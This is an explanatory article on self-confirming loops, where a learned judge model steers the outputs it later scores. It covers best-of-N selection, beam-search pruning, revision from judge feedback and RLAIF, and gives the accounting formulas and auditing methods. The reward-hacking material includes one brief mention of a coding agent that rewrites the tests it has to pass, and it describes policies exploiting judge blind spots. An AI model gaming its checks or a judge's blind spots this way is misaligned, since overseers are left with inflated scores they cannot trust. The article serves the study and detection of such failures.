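# Self-confirming loops when a learned judge steers the outputs it later judges

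## What is the loop, and where does it occur?

Developers of large language models often use another model, called a learned judge, to grade a model's answers. A learned judge can score thousands of answers in the time a person needs for a few, and it can grade answers to questions that have no answer key. Many systems use the judge's scores first to decide which answers to keep, revise or train on, and later to measure how good the resulting answers are. A self-confirming loop occurs when the judge steers outputs towards the kinds of answers it already scores highly, so that its later scores appear to confirm success whether or not the outputs got better.

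Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured a simple instance of the loop. A small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent problems from the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench. The same model then graded all 1,920 programs, seeing the problem and the program but no tests or reference solution. For each problem, the procedure returned a program the grader had accepted, if there was one. Zhou also ran every program against unit tests. The grader's acceptance rate exceeded the pass rate on these tests by 0.20 with one program per problem and by 0.588 (95% confidence interval 0.506 to 0.669) with 16. The share of returned programs that passed the tests rose only from 0.27 to 0.29.

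Those figures add up to an acceptance rate of about 0.47 without selection and 0.88 with it. Someone who read only the grader's scores would have concluded that selection had nearly doubled the quality of the code. Neither the writing model nor the grading model was trained or otherwise changed. The grader accepted close to half of all programs, many of them wrong, so sixteen attempts nearly always included one it would accept.

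### Generators, judges and true quality

The generator, usually called the policy when it is being trained, is the model that produces the outputs. The judge is the learned model that scores them. A reference-free judge, like the grader in the coding example, is given the question and the candidate answer but no known correct answer. Steering means using a judge's scores or comments to decide which outputs to keep, extend, revise or train on.

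True quality is what the system's builders actually want, such as a program that runs correctly, a sum that comes out right, or open-ended writing that careful readers would approve of. Observing it for every output is often impractical, so researchers estimate it on a sample with a held-out check, such as the unit tests in the coding example. A held-out check measures correctness but is kept from the judge and isn't used to steer the outputs.

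A blind spot is a kind of bad output that the judge scores as good. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces blind spots to compression. The quality of an answer depends on truthfulness, tone, safety and much else, but the judge has to reduce all of this to one score, so outputs of very different quality can get the same score. The survey's example is a valid proof and a fabricated argument that resembles one.

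Two kinds of judge that recur in the literature are reward models and process reward models. A reward model learns from pairs of responses in which people marked the one they preferred, and it gives each whole response a single score. A process reward model scores each step of a solution. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a common version that learns from labels marking the end of each reasoning step as correct, neutral or incorrect. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared a judge trained on step labels with one trained on outcomes by having each pick the best of 500 solutions to a mathematics problem, and the judge trained on step labels did significantly better. Step labels are useful partly because a check on the final answer passes any solution that reaches the right number by faulty reasoning, though the paper cautions that its dataset probably exaggerates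 this weakness.

The remaining kind of judge is a language model that a developer asks to grade, often called an LLM-as-a-judge. It may be an off-the-shelf model or one with extra training for grading. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines it as a function that takes one or more samples and a context, such as instructions or a rubric, and returns an evaluation. The samples can be other models' responses, dataset items that need labelling or filtering, an autonomous agent's actions, or the steps of an argument. This breadth is part of why the loop occurs in so many places, since the same general-purpose model can filter the training data, guide the search and grade the result.

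### Where judges steer

Steering takes four main forms, which differ in how early the judge intervenes and in what the intervention leaves behind.

| Form of steering | What the judge does first | What it scores later | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among finished outputs | Scores N complete outputs; the system returns the one with the highest score | The returned output | Neither model, only the choice of output |
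| Pruning partial outputs | Scores unfinished solutions; the system extends only the best few | The solutions that grow out of them | Neither model, though the generator never completes the pruned branches |
| Commenting on drafts | Scores or criticises a draft; the generator rewrites it | The rewritten draft | Neither model, only the text the generator works from |
| Supplying training data | Scores or ranks outputs; training pushes the generator towards the favoured ones | Outputs of the retrained generator | The generator, and also the judge where one model plays both parts |

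Choosing among finished outputs is called best-of-N. A judge can do reasonably well on a general test and still be poor at this task. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) examined 5,000 prompts with four responses each. The judge's scores correlated moderately with the reference labels overall (0.47), but using them to choose responses captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect choice would have brought over picking at random. Much of the overall correlation came from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing between two answers to the same prompt. Within a prompt the correlation was 0.27, and the judge's coarse scale left 67% of the pairs tied.

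With pruning, the same decision happens earlier. In the beam search of *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Reward-guided Tree Search* (2024), the generator proposes N candidate steps, a reward model scores them, and only the top B go on to the next round. The final solutions became more accurate, and steering by a learned judge often does raise true quality. The problem comes from using the same judge to measure the improvement.

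When a judge comments on drafts, the effect depends heavily on what the judge can see. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had a system revise its answers using feedback from a judge that could not see the material the answers had to respect. The revised answers were worse than the originals at following instructions and at answering questions. On instruction following, the loss grew with every round of revision, and it persisted when the judge saw the user's request without the accompanying constraints. Using a judge from another model family did not remove it either. As each revision brought the answer closer to what the judge could see, it moved the answer further from the requirements hidden from the judge.

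These three forms leave the models unchanged. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving systems, distinguishes revising an output, which improves one task, from updating a model's parameters, which carries over to every later task. The same distinction applies to mistakes, since a wrong choice in best-of-N affects only the current question, but one that enters the training data changes how the generator answers later questions.

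Training on a judge's verdicts is standard practice. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model's judgements replace human preference labels, and the policy can then inherit the judge's blind spots, as Wang and colleagues point out. The AI company Anthropic reports in *Claude's new constitution*, its statement of the values it wants its Claude models to have, that Claude produces several kinds of synthetic training data, including rankings of possible responses, which can be used to train future versions. Training on these rankings steers the new version, but it creates a self-confirming loop only if the ranking model's scores also serve as the evidence that the new version is better. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), another survey, uses the term "circular test" for a final evaluation whose judge comes from the same family as the training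 judge.

### Why the loop confirms itself

When a judge steers the outputs it later scores, those scores can hide both undervaluation and overvaluation. Suppose the judge undervalues correct programs written in an unusual style. The system discards them without running them, so no later score reveals that they worked. Suppose it also overvalues programs that are neatly laid out but wrong. The system keeps those, and the judge later counts them as successes. If the kept outputs become training data, the generator produces more of these wrong programs in the next round, and the increase looks like progress.

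*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase for training in which a model rewards itself. In each cycle, the model samples several answers to a question, derives a reward for each from its own outputs, and updates itself on those rewards. One common variant rewards the answer the model gives most often, so if the model is confidently wrong, training reinforces the error. The coding example shows that the loop can also occur without training or a model that rewards itself. It requires only that a judge score outputs that its own earlier scores selected.

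Game theorists have studied a related trap among people, called a self-confirming equilibrium. Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, define it as a state in which each player responds as well as possible given their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in play. Beliefs about situations that play never reaches may be false. For example, a firm may stay out of a market because it expects the incumbent to start a ruinous price war. If the firm is wrong, it will never find out, because it never enters. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming Equilibrium and the Lucas Critique*, explain that such a mistake can last indefinitely because the action it leads to produces no data that contradict it, and that correcting it takes enough experimentation with actions that seem unwise.

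The outputs that a judge discards correspond to the market the firm never enters, and checking a sample of them would correspond to experimenting. The parallel is imperfect because the judge is in a worse position than the firm. Players in a self-confirming equilibrium are right about what they observe, but a judge in a loop can be wrong even about the outputs it keeps, because its own score is the only feedback on them. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) gives the general principle that less informative feedback leaves more mistaken conjectures uncorrected. The judge's own score is close to the least informative feedback possible.

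Reward hacking is a broader term than the self-confirming loop. Wang and colleagues apply it whenever a model raises a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for the real goal, while degrading or bypassing the goal itself. Their survey includes systems with no learned judge, such as a coding agent that rewrites the tests it has to pass. The survey also cites a stricter definition, which requires that optimising the proxy make true performance worse. A loop can run without meeting that definition. In the coding example, true performance rose by two points, but the measurement was distorted and showed an improvement of about forty.

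### The accounting

The size of the false improvement follows from three quantities. Accuracy is the share of outputs that are correct by an outside check. The true-positive rate is the share of correct outputs that the judge accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. Accepted outputs are either correct or wrong, so the judge's pass rate is the sum of two parts:

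pass rate = accuracy × true-positive rate + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate

The judge–truth gap is the pass rate minus accuracy. Subtracting accuracy from both sides and collecting terms gives

gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × (1 − true-positive rate)

The first product measures wrong outputs that the judge accepts, and the second measures correct outputs that it rejects. The gap is largest when the judge accepts everything, and it can never exceed 1 − accuracy because no pass rate can exceed 1. Zhou makes this ceiling central to an account of which systems are at risk. Experiments can show how close a real system comes to it. In the coding example with sixteen candidates, the ceiling was 0.71 and the measured gap reached 0.588, or 83% of the ceiling. If a generator is right 95% of the time, no judge can overstate its results by more than five percentage points.

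In a mathematics experiment by the same author, accuracy before any training was 0.209, and the judge had a true-positive rate of 0.964 and a false-positive rate of 0.651. At these rates, 209 of 1,000 answers would be correct, and the judge would accept about 201 of them. It would also accept about 515 of the 791 wrong answers. The pass rate would therefore be 0.716, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy would be about 0.51, against a ceiling of 0.791. Although this judge rarely rejects a correct answer, 72% of the answers it accepts are wrong.

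The difference between the two acceptance rates, here 0.964 − 0.651 = 0.313, is the judge's discrimination. It allows a shorter version of the formula:

pass rate = false-positive rate + accuracy × discrimination

This form makes it easier to see why a rising pass rate is ambiguous. Ten more points of accuracy would lift the pass rate by 3.1 points if the judge's error rates stayed fixed, while ten more points on the false-positive rate would lift it by 7.9 if accuracy stayed fixed. For a generator this weak and a judge this lenient, making wrong answers more acceptable to the judge raises the pass rate more than making answers right. If discrimination falls to zero, the pass rate carries no information about accuracy.

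### A judge that steers nothing

The same formula helps to separate the loop from ordinary bias. A judge that steers nothing can still misreport quality. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work through a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. Its pass rate is too high whenever true accuracy is below 0.75 and too low whenever accuracy is above that. This kind of error has a remedy, which statisticians devised for imperfect diagnostic tests. People label a calibration sample, the sample yields estimates of the two acceptance rates, and the formula then runs backwards:

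accuracy = (pass rate − false-positive rate) ÷ discrimination

Lee and colleagues show that this correction stays valid when the proportion of correct answers differs between the calibration sample and the test. However, the judge's error rate on correct answers must be the same in both, and so must its error rate on wrong answers. This is a strong requirement even without steering. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had one judge grade two models' answers to biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. The judge's discrimination was 0.53 for one model's answers and 0.18 for the other's. When error rates differ like this, applying one shared correction to both models can reverse their ranking, and in one of Fiedler's cases it produced a confident verdict for the wrong model.

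Steering makes the same assumption less likely to hold, because it changes which wrong answers the judge evaluates. Suppose someone calibrates the judge using the worked case, and steering then fills the pool with more persuasive errors. The false-positive rate rises from 0.651 to 0.80, while accuracy stays at 0.209 and the true-positive rate at 0.964, so the pass rate rises to 0.834. The correction, still using the old rates, gives an estimated accuracy of 0.59, almost three times the true figure.

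## Why does a judge overrate the outputs it selects?

The loop is simplest in best-of-N, where the judge only picks a winner from N finished outputs. If the judge makes mistakes, its score will normally overstate the quality of the output it picks, even when selection works well. Discussions of what happens as N grows often confuse this with a different claim, that the returned output gets worse. That happens only when the judge's errors take certain forms, and researchers who looked for it across several tasks found it in few places.

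### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose the true quality of a generator's outputs follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The judge's score for each output is the output's true quality plus an error, which follows the same distribution but is independent of quality. This judge is unbiased, meaning that its scores on a random sample of outputs would be right on average.

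Quality and error each have variance 1, so the scores have variance 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.77, so the highest of 16 scores averages about 1.41 × 1.77 = 2.50. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average each makes up half of a high score. The winning output's quality therefore averages about 1.25, and the other 1.25 of its score is error.

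| Candidates (N) | Average winning score | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

Selection helps a good deal here, since the selected output is worth 1.25, which is better than 89% of what the generator writes. But its score of 2.50 suggests that it is better than 99%. Both columns keep rising with the number of candidates, N, but more and more slowly, because the expected maximum of N standard normal draws can't exceed √(2 log N). *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses this classical bound in its analysis of best-of-N. Going from 100 candidates to 1,000 adds about 0.52 to true quality and the same amount to the overstatement.

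A general formula appears in Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, a mathematical treatment of procedures that combine fallible judgements. Write V for the variance of the judge's error, λ for the share of the variance in scores that comes from true quality, and m for the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. The winner's score then exceeds its true quality by

overstatement = √(V × (1 − λ)) × m

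In the example, V is 1 and λ is ½. Doubling the standard deviation of the errors raises V to 4 and lowers λ to 0.2. With 16 candidates, the average winning score then rises to 3.95, while the winner's true quality falls to 0.79. Because the noisier judge gives its selected outputs higher scores, comparing two systems by those scores can favour the one with the worse judge.

V covers the whole error, including both lasting preferences and chance variation from one grading to the next. A larger sample reduces the chance variation. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studied systems in which a model rewrites its own instructions and keeps a rewrite if it scores better on a small set of test items. The items had known answers, so the error came from the luck of a small sample. When the system reused 16 items to choose rewrites, the final score exceeded accuracy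 on separate items by 13 to 20 points. With 256 items, the excess fell to between 1 and 5 points. A larger sample does much less to correct a learned judge's lasting preferences. If the judge overrates wrong programs that are neatly laid out, grading one of them ten times will mostly produce high scores.

### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts described this problem long before anyone used language models as judges. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that a person who estimates the value of several options and chooses the one with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than estimated. This happens even if every estimate is unbiased, because an option is more likely to be chosen when its estimate is too high.

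Smith and Winkler's simplest case has three equally good options and estimates with standard normal errors. The winning estimate is then too high by 0.85 on average. This excess shrinks as the options move apart in true value. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) puts it at 0.54, rather than the 0.22 first reported, when neighbouring options differ by one standard deviation of the error. At a difference of three standard deviations, the excess is 0.07, and the chance of picking the best option has risen from one in three to 98%. For best-of-N, this implies that the judge overrates its selections most on prompts where the candidates are about equally good, or equally bad, which are also the prompts where choosing among them gains least.

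Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy pulls each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, and pulls harder the noisier the estimate is. In the normal example, the right adjustment is to halve every score, which turns the winner's 2.50 into 1.25. Halving leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so the system still returns the same output and only the reported score becomes more accurate. Finding the right factor requires some outside measure of quality, because the scores alone aren't enough to tell how much of their spread is error.

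### Choosing with one estimate and evaluating with another

Another remedy comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward. The standard Q-learning algorithm estimates the long-run value of each action. It updates each estimate using the highest estimate among the actions available next, on the assumption that the agent will take that action. The highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high, and the update passes the excess on to other estimates.

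*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) shows how large this overestimation can get in a simulated game of roulette. The player could choose among 170 bets, almost all of which lose 5.3 cents per dollar on average, or leave without losing anything. After 100,000 rounds of updates under one standard learning schedule, Q-learning valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. A different schedule lowered the estimate to about $9.60, still far too high for a bet that loses money.

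Double Q-learning keeps two sets of value estimates and trains them on separate experience. It uses one set to choose an action and the other to estimate that action's value. Luck that made an action look good in the first set doesn't affect the second, so the second estimate of the chosen action is right on average. Van Hasselt proved that the method can underestimate the value of the best action, because the action chosen using the first set is sometimes not the best one. This isn't a problem when evaluating best-of-N, where the aim is to measure the quality of the output the system returned. In the normal example, a second judge with independent errors would give the winner of 16 an average score of 1.25, which equals its average true quality.

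The correction depends on that independence, and two learned judges often make the same mistakes. In *Double Q-learning for Value-based Deep Reinforcement Learning, Revisited*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) explain a similar problem with Double DQN, a popular adaptation of Double Q-learning for neural networks. It evaluates actions with an older copy of the network that selects them, so selection and evaluation are only partly separate. Across 57 Atari games, methods that trained two sets of estimates overestimated less than Double DQN and played better in aggregate.

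Splitting the data provides the same separation when the scores come from a benchmark. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026), a study of software that searches for better prompts, tested whether the search had discarded a better prompt than the one it chose. Picking the best of 5 to 17 candidates by their test scores and then using those same scores to measure the loss would have exaggerated it. For one estimate, the study therefore picked the best candidate on half of the test items and compared it with the final prompt on the other half, averaging over 200 splits. After correction for selection, the loss was −0.001, effectively zero.

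### When more candidates make the result worse

In the normal example true quality rises with every added candidate, so a decline needs some other explanation. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton did early quantitative work on the problem in 2022. As *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) summarises it, they measured how best-of-N overoptimises a reward model as N grows, which means that it pursues the score past the point where the score tracks what people want. A more recent paper, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, works out which judges cause a decline and at what N it begins. It starts from this identity:

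V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du

In the integral, u is an output's position when everything the generator might write for a prompt is ranked by the judge's score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, so u = 0.99 is the 99th percentile. Q(u) is the average true quality of the outputs at position u, and N·u^(N−1) is the weight that best-of-N gives that position. The highest-scoring candidate lies at or below u only if all N candidates do, which has probability u^N, and N·u^(N−1) is the rate at which this probability grows with u. The integral averages Q(u) using these weights, so V(N) is the average true quality of the returned output.

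With one candidate, the weight is the same at every percentile, and V(1) is the generator's average quality. With 64 candidates, the share of the weight above the 99th percentile is 1 − 0.99^64 = 0.47, so the system returns an output from the top 1% of scores nearly half the time. Standard tests of reward models average over the whole range, so almost all the outputs they use are ones that best-of-64 seldom returns.

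A hypothetical judge shows the effect. It ranks outputs perfectly up to the 99th percentile, with Q(u) = u, but gives the top 1% of scores to worthless outputs from a blind spot, with Q(u) = 0. A random output is worth 0.49 on average. As the judge chooses among more candidates, the winner's score keeps rising, but its average value peaks at 0.81 with nine or ten candidates and then falls. The average is 0.76 with four candidates, 0.51 with 64, and 0.36 with 100, which is well below random choice.

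The identity depends only on the order of the scores, so rescaling them can correct the reported number, as in Smith and Winkler's adjustment, but can't prevent a decline. V(N) can fall only if Q(u) falls somewhere. Gui and colleagues prove that V(N) never has more turning points than Q(u), and that a flaw in the top fraction δ of scores has little visible effect on V(N) until N approaches 1/δ. So a test with a limited number of candidates can't rule out a decline at larger N.

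The generator also limits best-of-N, which can return only outputs that the generator writes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that whether best-of-N finds a rare output that exploits the judge depends on how often such outputs occur. At least when the judge selects once per answer rather than at every step, an exploit that makes up one output in 1,000 appears in 1.6% of batches of 16 and 63% of batches of 1,000.

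### What an extreme score means

Whether Q(u) falls near the top depends on how the judge's largest errors are distributed. Gui and colleagues first treat the score as true quality, which is limited to a fixed range, plus an independent error. A very high score can then come from a very good output or a very large error.

The arithmetic is simplest when an answer is either correct, with quality 1, or wrong, with quality 0. An answer with score s is then either correct, with an error of s − 1, or wrong, with an error of s. The score multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by the likelihood of the first explanation divided by that of the second. A factor of 1 means that the score carries no information, and a factor below 1 means that it makes the answer less likely to be correct. The table gives the factor for four kinds of error, along with the long-run behaviour that Gui and colleagues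 derive.

| Judge's errors | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 5 | Score 10 | True quality as N grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian (normal), standard deviation 1 | 4.5 | 12 | 90 | about 13,000 | Keeps rising |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 | Rises to a plateau |
| Heavy-tailed (Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom) | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 1.5 | Peaks, then returns to the level of random choice |
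| Gaussian, standard deviation 2 for wrong answers and 1 for correct ones | 2.0 | 0.83 | 0.015 | almost 0 | Peaks, then falls below random choice |

Large Gaussian errors are so rare that an extreme score is far more likely to come from a correct answer than from a wrong one. Laplace errors become rarer by a constant factor with each added unit, so beyond a certain point a higher score is no further evidence that an answer is correct. If half of the generator's answers are correct, accuracy in the Laplace row levels off at 73%. With a heavy-tailed distribution, a huge error is nearly as likely as one that is a unit smaller, so the correct answer's one-unit advantage hardly matters and picking the highest score becomes little better than picking at random.

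The last row drops the assumption that errors are independent of quality, and it shows that a decline doesn't require heavy tails. Here the judge's scores vary more for wrong answers than for correct ones. Most wrong answers still score lower, but their scores are spread widely enough to fill the top of the range as well as the bottom. This looks much like a judge with a blind spot, which marks down most bad outputs but gives a few very high scores.

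Gui and colleagues checked the theory in simulations with 20,000 sets of candidates per setting. Student's t errors with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom produced a decline at every correlation between score and quality they tested. For the heaviest-tailed of these errors, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from 12 candidates to 32 and reduced the later loss without eliminating it. Where the noise was largest for bad outputs, even a judge with an average ranking accuracy of 83% caused a decline.

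### Auditing the top scores

The measure that Gui and colleagues propose for finding such judges, called tail excess, looks only at the outputs with the highest scores. Let μ be the average true quality of all outputs and τ the position where the top band begins, for example 0.875 for the top eighth. Then

tail excess = 1/(1 − τ) × ∫ from τ to 1 of (Q(u) − μ) du

The average advantage of a top-scoring output over a random one is negative when the outputs the judge scores highest are worse than the generator's average output. With 32 answers per prompt, this advantage is the share of correct answers among the four with the highest scores minus the share among all 32. Calculating it requires an outside check of correctness, such as an answer key or unit tests.

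The audit is used to set a budget cap, an upper limit on N. The tail excess is measured on one half of the prompts. If it is negative, the cap is the N from 1 to 32 that gave the best results on that half. Otherwise N stays at 32. The other half is used to test whether the cap helped, because a cap chosen and tested on the same prompts would look better than it is. Double Q-learning uses two sets of estimates for the same reason.

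For real data, Gui and colleagues used PPE, a public collection in which four language models had each answered questions in mathematics, science, general knowledge, Python programming and instruction following. They scored the answers with 13 reward models, giving 65 combinations of task and judge. Only six had negative tail excess, all in programming. One reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, gave its best results with two candidates and lost 5.9 percentage points of correctness by 32 candidates. Three others, including Nemotron-340B, the largest of the 13, lowered correctness from the second candidate onwards and lost between 7.6 and 17.1 points.

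The high-scoring wrong programs were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to parse, to define the requested function and to include a description of what it does. Gui and colleagues describe this pattern but don't claim that the programs' polish caused their high scores.

The budget cap raised correctness by an average of 9.2 points in the six failing combinations and 0.85 points across all 65. One of several cautious alternatives to plain best-of-N, a gentler rule that favours high scores without always taking the highest, did about as well. Tail excess predicted where a cap would help, but the judge's overall ranking accuracy predicted it almost as well. The data could not separate the two because four of the six reward models in the failing cases had ranking accuracy below 50% on the programming task. Those models were poor judges of code in general. The dangerous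 case in the theory, a judge that ranks well on average and fails only at the top, did not clearly appear.

The failures also depended on which model wrote the programs. Eurus-RM-7B had a tail excess of +0.130 on programs by Llama 3 8B and −0.127 on those by Claude 3 Haiku. A judge that passes the audit with one generator may fail it with another. Declines were rare in this collection, but that is weak evidence about newer models or much larger searches, because all four generators date from 2024 and N went no higher than 32.

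A separate experiment in mathematics used four reward models to select from up to 256 candidate answers by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two sets of problems. When the reward models were given both question and answer, none showed a statistically supported decline in the correctness of the selected answers as the number of candidates grew. With the question removed, correctness under one of them, Tulu-3 8B, peaked at four candidates on the harder set and fell 6 points by 256. The clear decline disappeared when the researchers put a placeholder where the question had been and kept the usual conversation format, so the unfamiliar format, rather than the missing question, may have caused much of it.

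### Best-of-16 with an accept-or-reject judge

In Zhou's code experiment, Qwen3-1.7B graded its own programs. It could only accept or reject each program, and the system chose at random among the accepted ones. The judge severely overrated the programs, though their true quality did not decline. With 16 candidates, the judge–truth gap reached 0.588, while the share of correct programs hardly changed. Repeating the experiment with fresh sets of programs gave a similar average gap of 0.547.

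It is a little surprising that selection helped so little, because in a related test with one program per problem, Zhou found that this judge accepted about 88% of correct programs and only 45% of wrong ones. If those rates had applied equally to every problem, a random accepted program would have been correct more than 40% of the time. The likely explanation is that success varied mostly between problems. It would then matter little which accepted program the system returned, because most would be correct if the generator could solve the problem and all would be wrong if it could not. The judge's verdicts also seem to have clustered by problem. With independent verdicts and an overall acceptance rate near one half, almost every problem would have had at least one accepted program out of 16, but the judge rejected all 16 for about one problem in eight.

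A two-valued verdict also gives the system no way to choose among the accepted programs. Landesberg gives an example of ties with four responses whose true qualities are 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A perfect judge would obtain 0.90, whereas a judge that gives all four the same top score obtains 0.74 on average, the same as picking at random. In terms of the identity, Q(u) is flat across the accepted programs. Once the batch contains one of them, adding more candidates does little to improve or worsen the result.

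Zhou then had other models judge the same 1,920 programs. With 16 candidates, the gap was 0.378 for the larger Qwen3-8B and 0.522 for Gemma-3-12B, a model from a different developer. In a smaller test, Ministral-3-8B judged its own answers to 30 competition mathematics problems. The gap there was 0.348, though nearly a third of the answers had no readable final result.

Two code judges, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B, were exceptions under a strict grading instruction, with gaps of −0.106 and −0.094. They rejected so many correct programs that their pass rates understated quality even after selection. Under a more lenient instruction, the gaps were 0.722 for Llama and 0.155 for Ministral on the same programs, with the same test results.

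## What changes when the judge steers every step of generation?

In best-of-N, the judge scores only finished outputs. Other methods use its scores while the generator is still writing, so the judge also influences which outputs get finished. Abandoning bad attempts early can save a lot of computation. But it also gives the judge many chances to discard every partial output that could have led to a correct answer, and if it does, no finished output will show the mistake.

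### Reweighting the next token

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. In token-level guided decoding, the judge estimates the chance of ending with a correct answer if the text continues with a given token. The system then adjusts the generator's probabilities:

new probability ∝ generator's probability × (judge's estimate)^α

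The symbol ∝ means that the system rescales the results to add up to 1, and the exponent α sets how strongly the judge steers. If α is 1 and the judge's estimates are exactly right, the system produces the same distribution of outputs as running the generator alone and keeping only the correct ones. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula of this kind for whole reasoning steps.

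Suppose the generator gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the judge estimates their chances of success at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. With the steering strength α at 1, the new probabilities are 0.33, 0.42 and 0.25. With α at 5, they are 0.003, 0.14 and 0.86. If the 0.9 estimate comes from a blind spot in the judge, strong steering raises the chance of that mistake from 10% to 86%. The other tokens still have some chance of being chosen, so a correct route remains possible.

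### One round of beam search

Beam search replaces these adjusted probabilities with a cut-off. After each step, the system keeps a fixed number of the best-scoring partial solutions, called the beam, and discards the rest.

In this example, the problem is to find the original price of a coat that costs $60 after a 20% discount. The answer is $75. The beam holds two partial solutions, A and B, and the generator produces two continuations of each. The scores below are invented.

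| Continues | Next step | Judge's score | Leads to $75? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The sale price is 80% of the original, so 0.8p = 60 | 0.71 | Yes | Discarded |
| A | The discount was 20% of $60, which is $12 | 0.78 | No | Kept |
| B | Add the 20% back by multiplying $60 by 1.2 | 0.83 | No | Kept |
| B | $60 is four fifths of the price, so one fifth is $15 | 0.64 | Yes | Discarded |

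Both steps the system keeps lead to $72. Every candidate in the next round will build on one of them, so unless the generator corrects the error, every finished solution will give the same wrong price. The judge may well score those solutions highly. Voting among them wouldn't help either, because their prices would all match.

Monte Carlo tree search can recover more easily from the judge's early mistakes. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) describes it as a repeated cycle of four operations. The system follows the tree of steps written so far to a promising partial solution, adds a new step, lets the generator finish the solution from there, and uses the judge's score for the finished solution to update the average of every step along the path. Steps with low averages get fewer visits, but the search can come back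 to them, so an early misjudgement wastes attempts but doesn't necessarily remove the branch.

### Why pruning differs from final selection

If the generator had finished all four solutions, as in best-of-N, the judge might still have chosen $72, but two of the solutions would have given the correct answer, $75. Anyone checking the batch against an answer key would have seen that the generator could solve the problem and that the judge had chosen badly. After pruning, the batch contains only wrong answers, so the same check still shows a failure, but the generator appears to be at fault. Someone has to finish the discarded branches to find the real cause.

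The risk of losing every correct path also grows with each pruning. If a pruning that starts with at least one correct path has a 95% chance of keeping one, the chance that one remains is about 60% after ten prunings (0.95^10) and 36% after twenty (0.95^20). For a 90% chance after twenty prunings, each pruning would need about a 99.5% chance of keeping a correct path.

These figures assume the same risk on every problem. If the easier half of the problems carried no risk and the harder half a 10% risk at each pruning, the average survival rate at the first pruning would still be 0.95. But correct paths would survive twenty prunings on 56% of problems, and all the losses would be on the harder half.

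### Wrong partial solutions that outrank every viable one

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, analyse how a single pruning goes wrong. They call a partial solution viable if some continuation of it reaches the correct answer. The judge's score is the true value of a partial solution, plus a systematic bias, plus independent normally distributed noise. In the simplest version the system keeps only the top candidate, so it fails exactly when some non-viable candidate outranks all the viable ones. Their theorem puts a floor under the probability of this:

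probability of failure ≥ Φ(λ/σ)^v × [1 − Φ((Γ + λ)/σ)^w]

Here v and w are the numbers of viable and non-viable candidates, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x. Γ is the largest lead that any viable candidate has over any non-viable one before noise is added.

The formula comes from setting a threshold at a distance λ above the best noise-free score of any viable candidate. The first factor is a lower bound on the probability that every viable candidate scores below the threshold. The second is a lower bound on the probability that at least one non-viable candidate scores above it. If both happen, a non-viable candidate has the top score. The inequality holds for every λ, so one can choose the value that gives the highest lower bound.

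The table works through a case where each viable candidate is better than each non-viable one by exactly one standard deviation of the noise.

| Candidates | Viable | Non-viable | Chance that a non-viable one comes top | Floor from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 45% | 22% |
| 16 | 1 | 15 | 74% | 49% |
| 16 | 4 | 12 | 33% | 14% |

Widening the search from four candidates to sixteen makes failure more likely if all the extra candidates are wrong, and less likely if a quarter of them are viable. So whether a wider search helps depends on the generator as well as the judge. A weak generator produces few viable candidates and many wrong ones that might get the top score by chance.

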